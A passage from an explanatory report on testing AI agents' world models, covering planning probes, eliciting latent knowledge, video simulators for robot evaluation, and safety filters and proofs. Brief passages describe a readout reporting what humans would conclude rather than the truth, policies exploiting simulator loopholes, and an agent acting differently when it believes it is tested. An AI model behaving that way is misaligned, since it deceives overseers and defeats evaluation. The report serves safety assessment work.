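Cifuentes cautions against reading too much into the extension to partial observation. The goals in that extension have no time limit, so after the first choice the agent can act optimally by moving at random, and it may reach a goal without noticing. The result might not hold if the goals had a time limit.

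Cifuentes also gives simpler questions that recover the model from a deterministic agent, such as a choice between tipping the glass once and keeping it upright s times in a row. Even these questions need very long goals to reveal a rare hazard. If the swing tips the glass 1% of the time, the best possible agent chooses the single tip only when s reaches 459.

### Plans inside policies trained without a model

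To find out whether a policy plans, researchers have to look inside it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a DRC agent that played Sokoban. They guessed that a plan would record, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Simple probes trained on the agent's activations predicted both directions far more accurately than similar probes trained on the board. The predicted directions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

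The researchers then edited the plan. In levels with a short and a long path, they changed the activations to represent "never" on the short path and a step onto the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size had this effect in 28% to 34% of cases. Similar edits to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the agent acts on the plan. In the forecasting study, the plan was probably also present in DRC's activations, but a general-purpose forecaster had to learn its format from examples, which may explain why the activations helped only moderately.

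Other studies have found similar signs of planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced how a Sokoban network builds its plan. On one very large level, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed. After the researchers adjusted the network's weights, the plan reached further and the agent succeeded. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews work that found that the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns.

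*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) decoded a foraging agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal state. The agent could simply be following a habitual route, so this result alone is weaker evidence of planning than an edited plan.

These methods depend on a good guess about how the network represents a plan. In Sokoban, an assessor can base that guess on the squares of the board. For the agent that runs a company, a plan might involve a customer's trust or a competitor's reaction, and the assessor would have to guess how the network represents those.

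### When a readout learns what people would say

A more basic difficulty is that the person who labels a probe's training data, saying which glasses are upright, can be wrong. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the general problem of getting a model to report what it has represented about the world when people can't check the answer. Their example was a planner that searches for actions whose predicted camera footage looks good. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the problem's central distinction as one between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence.

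Suppose people label 1,000 pictures of the table, and in 20 of them the glass has tipped over behind the plates, where the camera can't see it. The labellers mark all 20 as upright. If the latent state correctly represents every glass, a direct translator agrees with 98% of the labels and a human simulator agrees with all of them. Training on these labels therefore favours the human simulator. Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't help, and removing the 20 bad ones only produces a tie, because the two readouts agree wherever people can see clearly.

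Even a perfect picture decoder has a similar limitation, because engineers train it to reproduce what the camera sees. If the latent state encodes that the glass has tipped over behind the plates, the decoder will still draw the plates.

For the arm, an assessor can measure the problem in a simulator, which records the true position of every object. The assessor trains one readout on labels from people who see only the front camera's view, and another on the true positions. If both are right about visible glasses but only the second is right about hidden ones, the latent state contains the hidden glasses' positions and the first readout misses them. On the real table, a second camera behind the plates can supply better labels. The company agent can't be checked this easily, because nobody has a complete record of what its customers and competitors intend.

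Most attempts to solve the problem have used language models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the text. Probes could usually still read the correct answer from the middle layers. The best probe recovered 89% of the performance lost when the models answered untruthfully, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This is encouraging, but the researchers could train the probe on answers they knew were right, which isn't possible in the difficult cases, where the people who supply the labels don't know the answers.

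*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* gives the language model information during training about how good its evaluator is, across a range of quality. At deployment, the operators ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The method relies on the model extrapolating to an evaluator better than any in its training. The model could instead learn to imitate what a slightly more careful person would say, and an overseer who knows less than the model would have trouble telling the difference.

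## Testing the agent in simulated worlds

The tests so far examine parts of the agent separately or execute one plan at a time. An assessor also needs to watch the whole agent observe, act and observe again before it handles a real glass. Real trials are slow as well as risky. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a robotics project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials.

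A simulator takes the agent's action and returns what the cameras would show next. In a closed-loop test, the agent uses that picture to choose its next action. In a replay, the tester feeds the simulator recorded actions and looks only at the outcome. A replay is simpler but can't show how the agent reacts. For example, if the simulator draws a glass 5 cm too far left, the agent in a closed-loop test will steer around the wrong spot, while the actions in a replay will stay the same.

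Nearly all the agents in the studies below are policies that control robot arms. The same tests work for a planner, since the simulator needs only the planner's actions. But a planner searches for weaknesses in a model, so a simulator accurate enough for policies may not be for a planner.

### Physics simulators and learned simulators

In a physics simulator, engineers write the rules of motion and build a 3D model of every object. The assessor can read off the exact distance between gripper and glass and restart from the same state as often as needed. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that somebody has to create each object, that soft objects and people are hard to simulate, and that making the pictures resemble real camera images can take months.

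A learned simulator is a world model that generates video in response to actions. It can start from a photograph of the actual table, so nobody has to model the glass by hand. But when Ma and colleagues rolled out several video models for 40 seconds, general-purpose ones often began plausibly before the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. Visual stability was a misleading guide to how well a model evaluated policies. Two common measures of stability correlated negatively with human ratings of the rollouts (−0.45 and −0.42), because a frozen video scores well on stability even though it doesn't respond to any action.

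### The Veo study

The Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings to predict future camera images from the current ones and a list of future robot poses. Their robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras (one above, one at the side and one on each wrist). The model generates all four views as tiles of a single image.

Each test began with real images from the four cameras and a written instruction. The policy output the robot's movements, the video model generated the resulting views, and the policy used those views to output the next movements. After eight seconds, a person judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

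The team tested eight versions of one policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. They varied the objects' positions, the clutter and the backdrop, and they reworded the instructions, translated them or added typos. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction, which they then also ran on real robots. The whole study used more than 1,600 real trials.

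The video model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose roughly linearly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low, so they could show which policies were better but not how often each would succeed.

To measure ranking errors, the team used mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it finds the worst ranking mistake involving that policy, measured by the real difference in success, and then averages these over all n policies:

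$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} v_{ij}, \qquad v_{ij} = \begin{cases} |R_i - R_j| & \text{if the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

R_i is the real success rate of policy i. In this example with three policies, the simulator ranks B above A, although A's real success rate is 0.2 higher.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Worst violation |
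|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13. A perfect ranking would score zero. Ranking two almost equally good policies in the wrong order adds little to the MMRV, which is sensible if the aim is to pick the best policy.

A simulator can have a perfect MMRV even when its predicted success rates are very wrong. If the simulator had predicted 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the MMRV would be zero and the correlation with real success would be 0.99, but policy C would still appear to succeed 96% of the time when it really succeeds 30% of the time. An assessor deciding whether C is fit for use needs accurate success rates as well as the correct ranking.

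Other learned simulators have also ranked policies well. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, a 2026 paper on modelling failures, a simulator predicted outcomes for six policies in 90 matched real sessions each, with an MMRV of 0.002 and a correlation of 0.983. However, it replayed the policies' recorded actions, so no policy had to act on images it generated. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.99 between success in their video model and success in a physics simulator, rather than on a real robot.

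### Edited scenes and the search for unsafe behaviour

The Gemini Robotics Team also tested situations unlike the training data. They used an image editor to change the overhead picture, and a version of Veo generated the other three views. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could.

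For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect its success least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The MMRV across the four kinds of change was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, though the predicted success rates were again too low. Comparing five policies worked well for the cloth and the toys but less well for unfamiliar objects, because every policy did badly with them. The videos suggested that many of these failures happened because the policy reached for a more familiar object. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

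The team used the same tools to search for unsafe behaviour. They generated pairs of pictures and requests, and a language model kept only those that contained a hazard and left something ambiguous, such as which object to take or where to put it. The team excluded plainly dangerous requests, since a filter can reject those before the robot moves. In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

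This is good evidence that a learned simulator can find real hazards. But the study presents examples and doesn't give the number of scenes tried or hazards missed. Rebuilding the scenes that looked dangerous can expose false alarms but not missed hazards, so an assessor also has to rebuild a random sample of the scenes that looked safe.

The team also reports that contact with small objects is still difficult, and that in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Each test lasted only eight seconds, so it might end before the arm's plate reached the glass.

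### Simulators that predict success too often

Several 2026 studies found that video models overestimated robots' success rates, whereas the Veo study underestimated them. Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so a video model trained on them can learn to show the task being completed whatever the robot does.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this optimism bias and define it as the share of failing action sequences for which the model predicts success. They altered the actions in successful recordings in six ways, such as loosening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. For models that take written instructions, they described the same mistakes in words. An automated judge then used late frames of each video to assess whether the task appeared to succeed.

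The six models that take raw robot commands showed success for 51% to 87% of the altered actions. The six that take written instructions did so for 13% to 69%. Further training on successful demonstrations seemed to make this worse. After this training, one model, DreamDojo, completed 92% of ordinary tasks, up from 14%, but preserved 23% of failures, down from 49%.

A model that could never depict a finished task would preserve every failure, so part of the decline in DreamDojo's scores may just mean that it had become able to depict success. The benchmark also assumes that the altered actions fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same six kinds of alteration at several strengths and executed the results in a physics simulator. In one set, 484 of the altered sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded. The two studies may have used different strengths,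 but a predicted success may be correct, so it shouldn't be counted as an error until someone has checked that the altered actions fail.

Xu and colleagues still found the bias in the 484 confirmed failures, where a robot model trained on the standard data gave 80% a success-like score. They saw the same problem with a real robot arm moving a cup. When a video model was trained only on successful demonstrations, its predictions for failed attempts looked more like success than failure 90% of the time.

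Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, found that the error was largest for weak policies. They replayed 240 action sequences from four policies and compared the outcomes in generated video with those in a physics simulator. For the comparison model, the best-fitting line was

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{true success} + 0.087$$

The predicted success rate is about right for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time (91%), but nearly double the true rate for one that succeeds 10% of the time (18%). Many of the extra successes came from missed grasps after which the simulated object rose with the gripper anyway.

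*GroundedDream* reports the same pattern in closed-loop tests. Two learned simulators overestimated success, especially for weaker versions of the policy, which made good and bad versions look more alike. This matters most early in development, when the agent being assessed is most likely to be weak.

### Failures for the wrong reason

A simulator can also predict the right success rate and still misrepresent how the agent fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran policies in closed loop inside seven world models and compared these runs with matched runs in physics simulators. It also tested six of the models against a real humanoid robot. The largest comparison covered five policies on 20 two-armed tasks, with 50 reference runs for each combination.

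They repeated the reference runs to see how much results vary by chance, and the five policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.94 with the originals. The best world model reached a correlation of 0.60, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. These results are far worse than the Gemini Robotics Team's, so an assessor can't assume that a new learned simulator ranks policies correctly just because another one did.

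Agreement on the stage at which policies failed was even weaker, with a correlation of at most 0.10. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on the DreamDojo videos would try to fix placing rather than grasping, which was the more common failure in the reference runs.

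Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy start to fail. They chose 60 pairs of similar conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the difference again with fresh runs. The world models underestimated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons (95%). In one case, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points.

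A simulator can understate the change between two conditions without predicting too much success. It may predict failure in both, or put the change in slightly the wrong place. The assessor can't use such a simulator to decide how close to the glass the arm may safely pass. That decision requires real measurements on both sides of the proposed limit.

### Why the direction of the error matters

If a simulator predicts too many spills, engineers waste time on a safe arm or run more real trials than they need, but if it predicts too few, they may deploy an arm that hurts somebody. Suppose the arm knocks over the glass in 2% of real runs, and the simulator turns four out of five of those runs into clean deliveries. The simulated spill rate will be 0.4%, and the arm will pass a test that allows 1%.

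The Veo study's success rates measure completed tasks rather than harm, so low rates should not be treated as a safety margin. A video in which the gripper misses the plate lowers predicted success but shows no danger to anyone. The same simulator could underestimate success and still miss most spills. An assessor should therefore measure the simulator's error separately for each type of harm.

With enough paired runs, an assessor can correct for a consistent bias. Based on the line above, a prediction of 18% would suggest a true rate of about 10%. The correction holds only for agents and scenes like those in the paired runs. It also fails if the simulator shows the same result for safe and unsafe actions, because no adjustment can recover the missing difference.

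Assessors should always ask how often a simulator scores failures as successes and how often it marks successes as failures, because making it more pessimistic can improve the first number without making it more useful. Xu and colleagues trained their models on confirmed failures, along with altered actions that still succeeded. The share of failures with success-like scores fell from 80% to an average of 38% across four training runs. In the run they analysed most closely, the share of successful actions wrongly marked as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On a harder set of tasks, the model gave success-like scores to only 2.5% of failures, but it also marked 99% of successes as failures.

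Li and colleagues tried to reduce the bias without collecting new robot failures. They altered recorded movements, generated videos of the results and used a judge trained on 44,900 labelled videos to reward the model for avoiding visible defects. The share of videos with faulty interactions, such as an object floating after losing its support, fell from 48% to 6%. The average error in predicted success was 7.1 percentage points, versus 12.9 for the comparison model. But the judge evaluates only the video, so it may reward one that looks plausible even if something went wrong out of view.

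### Searching for rare dangerous futures

Even a good simulator may not show a rare accident in an ordinary test. Many video models start from random noise, and different noise gives different futures for the same action. If 2% of those futures contain a spill, ten videos have an 18% chance of showing a spill, and a 95% chance requires about 150 videos. Seo and colleagues report that current models can take several minutes to generate one video.

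Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search for the noise that leads to the accident instead of waiting for it. Their method, also called StressDream, generates a video and asks a vision-language model whether it shows a described event, such as "the coffee beans spill". It then changes the noise ε in small steps:

$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon + \eta\,\nabla_{\epsilon}\big[\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}) + \text{plausibility}(\epsilon)\big]$$

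The first two terms push the search towards a video in which the event happens, and η sets the step size. The last term keeps ε statistically similar to ordinary random noise. Without it, the search can produce videos that the model would almost never generate by itself.

StressDream found 94% of 100 recorded robot failures from six tasks, while random sampling found 54%. A method that always produced an accident would find 100%, so false alarms matter too. In videos of a closed bag or a bag of sticky sweets, StressDream produced no spill. In a toy driving problem where the dangerous routes could be computed, it found most of them and rarely flagged a safe one. Without the plausibility term, it flagged many safe routes.

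They also used the results in training, giving less weight to demonstrations that could end in failure in the searched videos. The policy's success rate on the real robot rose from 39% to 71%.

For the arm, an assessor could describe the failure as "the glass tips over", run the search on a few hundred planned movements and try the suspicious ones on a real table with a plastic glass. The search shows that an accident is possible according to the world model, but not how often it would happen. Seo and colleagues also warn that the vision-language model's score may rise without any meaningful change in the video.

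### Simulators for driverless cars

In driving, a simulator must also account for how other people react. If a tester replays recorded traffic and the test car brakes earlier than the original car did, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and may hit it. A learned simulator can instead make the driver behind brake or swerve, but these reactions have to be realistic. If simulated drivers always give way, the simulator will overestimate how safe an aggressive car is.

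Seo and colleagues applied StressDream to Vista, a model that generates front-camera views for a car's planned route. They used 100 scenes covering eight kinds of dangerous event and 200 scenes just before a collision. The search produced the described events more often than random sampling. An automated evaluator scored the videos, and the researchers didn't test whether the results predict a real car's accident rate, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for robot arms.

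They ran the search on two versions of Vista, the original and one trained on collision videos. The original, whose training data contained no collisions, couldn't produce them even when the search pushed it towards them. When a search finds no collisions, the reason may therefore be only that the simulator never learned to produce them. Before trusting such a result, an assessor should check that the simulator can reproduce known accidents.

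The Gemini Robotics Team notes that the driving company Wayve also uses edited scenes to evaluate safety, with its GAIA-3 model. A tester can add a pedestrian to the road this way without endangering anyone, but the generated pedestrian may not move as a real one would.

### When the agent and the evaluator share errors

Like the members of an ensemble, an evaluator trained on the same recordings as the arm's world model f may repeat its mistakes. The chance that a dangerous error gets past both is

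$$P(\text{missed}) = P(f \text{ is wrong}) \times P(\text{evaluator is wrong} \mid f \text{ is wrong})$$

If 100 of 1,000 plans are dangerous because f is wrong about the glass, an evaluator that misses 20% of accidents, independently of f, would let 20 of them through. An evaluator with the same gaps as f might let 90 through. Both evaluators could be equally accurate on ordinary plans, so average accuracy won't reveal the problem.

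Model exploitation makes this worse if the agent was trained in the simulator used to evaluate it. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends checking whether a policy can exploit visual artefacts, false contacts, loopholes in the reward or mistakes about when an episode ends. An assessor can do this by training a policy to score well in the simulator, then running it in a different environment and measuring how far its success rate falls.

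A related limit, noted in *GroundedDream*, is that its world model stays fixed while the policy improves, so the policy may reach situations the model never learned about. A simulator that was accurate for an earlier version of an agent may therefore need retesting after the agent is updated.

The table compares sources of evidence about the arm. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Evidence | Errors it may share with the agent | What it can add |
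|---|---|---|
| The agent's own world model | All of them | Harms that the agent predicts but its cost function underrates |
| A second model trained on the same recordings | Gaps in the recordings, such as missing collisions | Errors caused by one network's design or training run |
| A video model with broad pretraining and the same robot recordings | How this robot's actions affect objects | Some knowledge of spills and breakage from other video |
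| A physics simulator | Few, unless the agent also trained in it | Exact distances and contacts for rigid objects |
| Real trials with a plastic glass | None of the model's errors | What really happens, in a small number of scenes |

### Getting independent evidence

Assessors can also create test data with Xu and colleagues' method of altering the actions in successful recordings and executing them. The successes and failures share a starting point, so a simulator can't get the answers right by recognising the scene. They also found that training on these altered actions helped a model separate success from failure much better than training on the same number of fresh policy failures. Once engineers have trained a simulator on these cases, the assessor needs new ones to test it.

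The test scenes must also stay out of training. Ma and colleagues trained and tested their models on separate episodes, with unseen object layouts in the test set, and included failures as well as successes. An assessor should choose scenes in the same way and keep them from the teams that build the agent and the simulator. The number of real trials needed depends on how much risk people will accept, so setting it is part of the deployment decision.

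The person or model judging the videos can also share the simulator's errors. Ma and colleagues trained an automated judge that gave the same score as people for 88% of more than 5,000 videos. But when they asked a general vision-language model to rate the physical interaction in videos, its ratings correlated slightly negatively with how well the simulators matched reality. Zhang and colleagues had two AI systems label each outcome and an expert settle disagreements. Because both systems could be wrong even when they agreed, people also checked a sample of those cases, and their labels matched the systems' labels in 97% of them.

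Cases where simulators disagree are good candidates for real trials. If the physics simulator shows the plate hitting the glass and the video model shows it passing safely, one of them is wrong, and a single trial with a plastic glass may show which. Some cases where the simulators agree are also worth testing, mainly those with liquids, hidden objects or unusually fast movements, where both kinds of simulator are weak.

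For the agent that runs a company, engineers could build a copy of the company's software and have language models play the customers and suppliers. If the same language model runs the agent and plays the customers, both may make the same errors, and simulated customers might be satisfied with a misleading sales message that real ones would complain about. Using different models and comparing simulated replies with real past replies would both help. The agent may also misjudge whether it is in a test or the real world and act differently as a result, a problem that didn't arise in the robot-arm studies.

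## Blocking unsafe actions with filters and proofs

Some faults will get past every test, so engineers also build safeguards to stop bad actions while the agent is running. Each safeguard needs a model that predicts an action's outcome, a statement of what is forbidden, and a check that compares the prediction with that statement. The arm already has a model, f, but a safeguard that uses f may share the planner's mistakes. The evidence on filters comes from simulated and real robot arms, and the evidence on proofs mostly from software. The last proposal, a predictor without goals, rests so far on mathematical argument.

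### Finding the point of no return

Once a glass of water has tipped past its balance point, a robot arm can't stop it from spilling, so a safeguard has to act before then. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes Latent Safety Filters, which use a world model to identify when to act.

People first label recorded pictures as failures or not. A small network, l, learns from the labels to give a latent state z a positive number if it is safe and a negative one if the failure has happened. A second function, V, looks ahead:

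$$V(z) = \min\Big(l(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big)$$

Here, V is the lowest value of l that the robot will reach, now or later, if it does everything it can to avoid failure. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failing, even if it hasn't failed yet. This V is unrelated to the predicted reward that TD-MPC2 uses.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the arm can only push forward or retreat.

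| State | l | Retreating leads to | Pushing leads to | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gripper clear of the glass | 3 | State 1 | State 2 | 3 |
| 2. Gripper touching the glass | 1 | State 1 | State 3 | 1 |
| 3. Glass past its balance point | 1 | State 4 | State 4 | −2 |
| 4. Water on the table | −2 | State 4 | State 4 | −2 |

The computation of V starts with V equal to l in every state and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. State 3 gets min(1, −2) = −2, because both actions lead to the spill. State 2 gets min(1, max(3, −2)) = 1, because the arm can still retreat.

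Suppose the arm is in state 2 and the planner proposes a push. The filter uses f to predict that the push would lead to state 3. V is negative there, so the filter makes the arm retreat instead. A filter that checked only l would have allowed the push, since l is still 1 in state 3.

A real latent state is far too large for a table. In the robot experiments it had 256 × 384 numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues trained one network to approximate V and another to choose the escape action, both entirely on the world model's predictions. The exact formula would guarantee safety if f and l were perfect, but they acknowledge that the trained version has no formal guarantee. They set the filter to intervene at V = 0.3 instead of 0 to leave a margin.

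### The bag of sweets

The filter's hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of lifts without spills and 150 of lifts that spilled Skittles.

The filter needs only the proposed action, so it can work with any controller, including a person. When a person steering the arm pulled the bag up sharply by its closed end, the filter overrode the movement. It slowed side-to-side movements made with the same grip, and it did not intervene when the person held the bag by its open end.

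Nakamura and colleagues then tested two policies that imitated human demonstrations. They had deliberately trained the weaker one on bags that were sealed inside, so it had never learned that lifting by the closed end causes spills. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, losing a single sweet in three of those lifts and 24% of the bag in the fourth. The stronger policy dropped one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hurt its performance. The samples are small, but the drop in the amount spilled is large enough to be convincing.

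### When the filter's model is wrong

The filter relies on f in training and at run time. If f wrongly predicts that retreating from state 3 sets the glass upright again, V in state 3 is min(1, max(1, −2)) = 1, and the filter allows the push that causes the spill.

The robot experiments include a real case of this. The filter still prevented spills when Nakamura and colleagues changed the colour of the Skittles bag or put a black cloth on the table. When they switched to M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer, it failed to prevent spills with two varieties, although with one of these it intervened too late. They suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags well enough but that the world model had no basis for predicting how those bags would move.

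A wrong model can also make the filter too cautious. In a simulated driving task, the world model was trained on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left, so the filter treated positions as hopeless if the car could escape only by turning right.

UNISafe addresses the optimistic errors by treating the model's own uncertainty as a hazard. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, illustrate the problem with a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a certain forbidden area. When the model imagined the car driving in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The jump ended in a familiar state, so looking only at the predicted state would not have revealed the error. UNISafe therefore measures how much an ensemble disagrees about the step from one state to the next. Call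 this u. The filter then replaces l with

$$\tilde{l}(z,u) = \min\big(l(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\big)$$

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ sets the scale. In the example, let κ be 1, ε be 0.5, and u be 0.9 for the imagined rescue of the tipping glass. The rescue now scores −0.4, so V in state 3 is at most −0.4 and the filter blocks the push. Uncertainty penalties in planning make such a plan more expensive, whereas here the filter forbids it.

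To set ε, the engineers run the ensemble on familiar recordings that they kept out of training. They give each recording one score, close to the highest uncertainty the ensemble showed on it. With 99 recordings and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, ε is the 95th smallest score. In a driving test where the training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% after the researchers raised it by 0.3.

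The calibration limits how often the filter flags familiar situations but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, although an assessor would prefer a limit on the misses. The filter also assumes that the robot starts somewhere safe and familiar and that no unknown disturbance occurs. In the slippery-floor test described earlier, the ensemble became more confident as its errors grew, and a filter based on a similar measure could easily miss such a change.

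UNISafe did help on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where the hazard is a falling tower. In replays of 50 recordings that had ended in a collapse, fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the earlier filter.

### What the protection costs

An assessor needs to see unfinished tasks as well as failures, because a filter that stops every movement would prevent every accident. The table shows results from two simulated tasks. In both, the filtered agent was a Dreamer policy trained with a penalty for failures.

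| Task | Safeguard | Finished safely | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block from between two others | None at run time | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Same | SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Same | SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Same | Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Pull out the middle block of a stack | None at run time | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Same | Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
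| Same | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Same | UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

On the first task, the fall from 18 failures to 10 could partly be chance, because each row covers only 50 attempts. Each row for the second task covers 1,000. SQRL is a filter that estimates the probability that an action will lead to a future violation and overrides the action if that probability is above a limit. Halving the limit prevented three accidents in 50 but also stopped the robot from finishing most of its tasks.

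UNISafe halved the failure rate on the second task and, unusually, also raised the success rate, because many attempts that would have ended in a fallen block now succeeded. It intervened far more often than the ordinary filter (38% against 7%) and left 8% of attempts unfinished. The cruder measure in the last row, which combines uncertainty from the model's limited knowledge with ordinary randomness, led to slightly fewer failures, but the robot froze much more often. Even with the best of these filters, about a fifth of attempts failed, which would be unacceptable in tasks where failure is more serious than a fallen block.

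Shielding is an older approach that doesn't need a learned model at run time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, engineers write a simplified model of the agent's surroundings and a rule in formal logic. A program works out in advance which actions could lead to breaking the rule, and the shield blocks only those. The rule always holds if the hand-written model covers everything that can happen.

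The simulated car gives some idea of how much safety is lost by using a learned model instead of the true equations of motion. Nakamura and colleagues chose 250 difficult starting positions from which the exact solution, computed from those equations, keeps the car safe. A network trained with the equations kept the car safe in 246 cases, and the latent filter, which had to learn everything from pictures and the car's heading, did so in 240. The results are close, but the car has only three state variables, and the same comparison can't be made for a bag of sweets because nobody has its equations of motion.

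Engineers could use both a shield and a learned filter on the arm. A shield with its own distance sensor can keep the gripper 10 cm from the glass, whatever f predicts, and the learned filter can handle hazards that nobody can define as a distance. The shield will sometimes block a useful movement, such as picking up the glass.

Safe training puts the protection into the agent itself. Wang and colleagues list SafeDreamer as a representative example in their survey. Its developers, Weidong Huang and colleagues (2023), gave a Dreamer agent a second predictor, for safety costs, and trained it to maximise

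$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - b)$$

J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected safety cost and b the budget for that cost. The weight λ rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. The reported safety cost is almost zero on a set of simulated tasks where robots have to avoid hazards. However, the budget limits only the average cost, so an arm with a budget of one spill per hundred deliveries can keep spilling at that rate. Safe training also gives no protection in situations the training didn't include, so it works better alongside a filter than as a replacement for one.

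### From filters to proofs

A filter's V is a trained guess. David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the guess with a proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has the same parts as a shield, in a more general form:

- A world model describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
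- A verifier checks a proof that the agent meets the specification in that world model.

The specification can be probabilistic. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. The proof is a certificate that may be very hard to find but is easy to check. An untrusted AI can therefore search for it, as long as people trust the small program that checks it.

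A simple certificate gives every state a danger score B that is never negative and is 1 once the glass has spilled. The checker confirms that, under the arm's controller, the average next score is never higher than the current one. The chance of ever spilling the glass is then at most the value of B in the starting state.

| State | B | What happens next, according to the model | Average next B |
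|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the glass | 0.01 | Near the glass 10%, delivered 90% | 0.01 |
| Near the glass | 0.1 | Spilled 8%, delivered 92% | 0.08 |
| Delivered | 0 | Stays delivered | 0 |
| Spilled | 1 | Stays spilled | 1 |

No average exceeds the score in its row, so the chance of a spill is at most 1%. The model's exact figure is 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.8%. The method can work for long tasks because the checker only has to examine one step from each state, not a whole delivery. But if half of the arm's close passes really end in a spill, rather than the 8% the model assumes, the true figure is 5%. The proof is still correct about the model, but the 1% limit doesn't hold for the real arm.

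Proofs have worked best for software, where the system being modelled is itself a set of exact rules. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls what other programs can do. In August 2026, the verification company Proofcraft completed the proof that seL4 isolates applications from one another on 64-bit Arm processors (Proofcraft, 2026). If a published list of assumptions holds, no application can alter another or learn its data without permission. According to Ammann, components such as seL4 also withstood sustained attack by professional testers in an earlier US programme that included a manned helicopter.

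This is useful for AI agents even though it doesn't involve predicting the physical world. It can help prove that the arm's planner can't alter the program behind the emergency stop, or that the company agent can reach the bank only through a payment gateway. Verified isolation would also strengthen the sandboxes that LeCun blamed for the July 2026 break-in, but only against routes that the proof's assumptions describe.

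### What Safeguarded AI has produced

The largest attempt to make such proofs practical is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let powerful AI control things like energy networks only with a mathematical guarantee.

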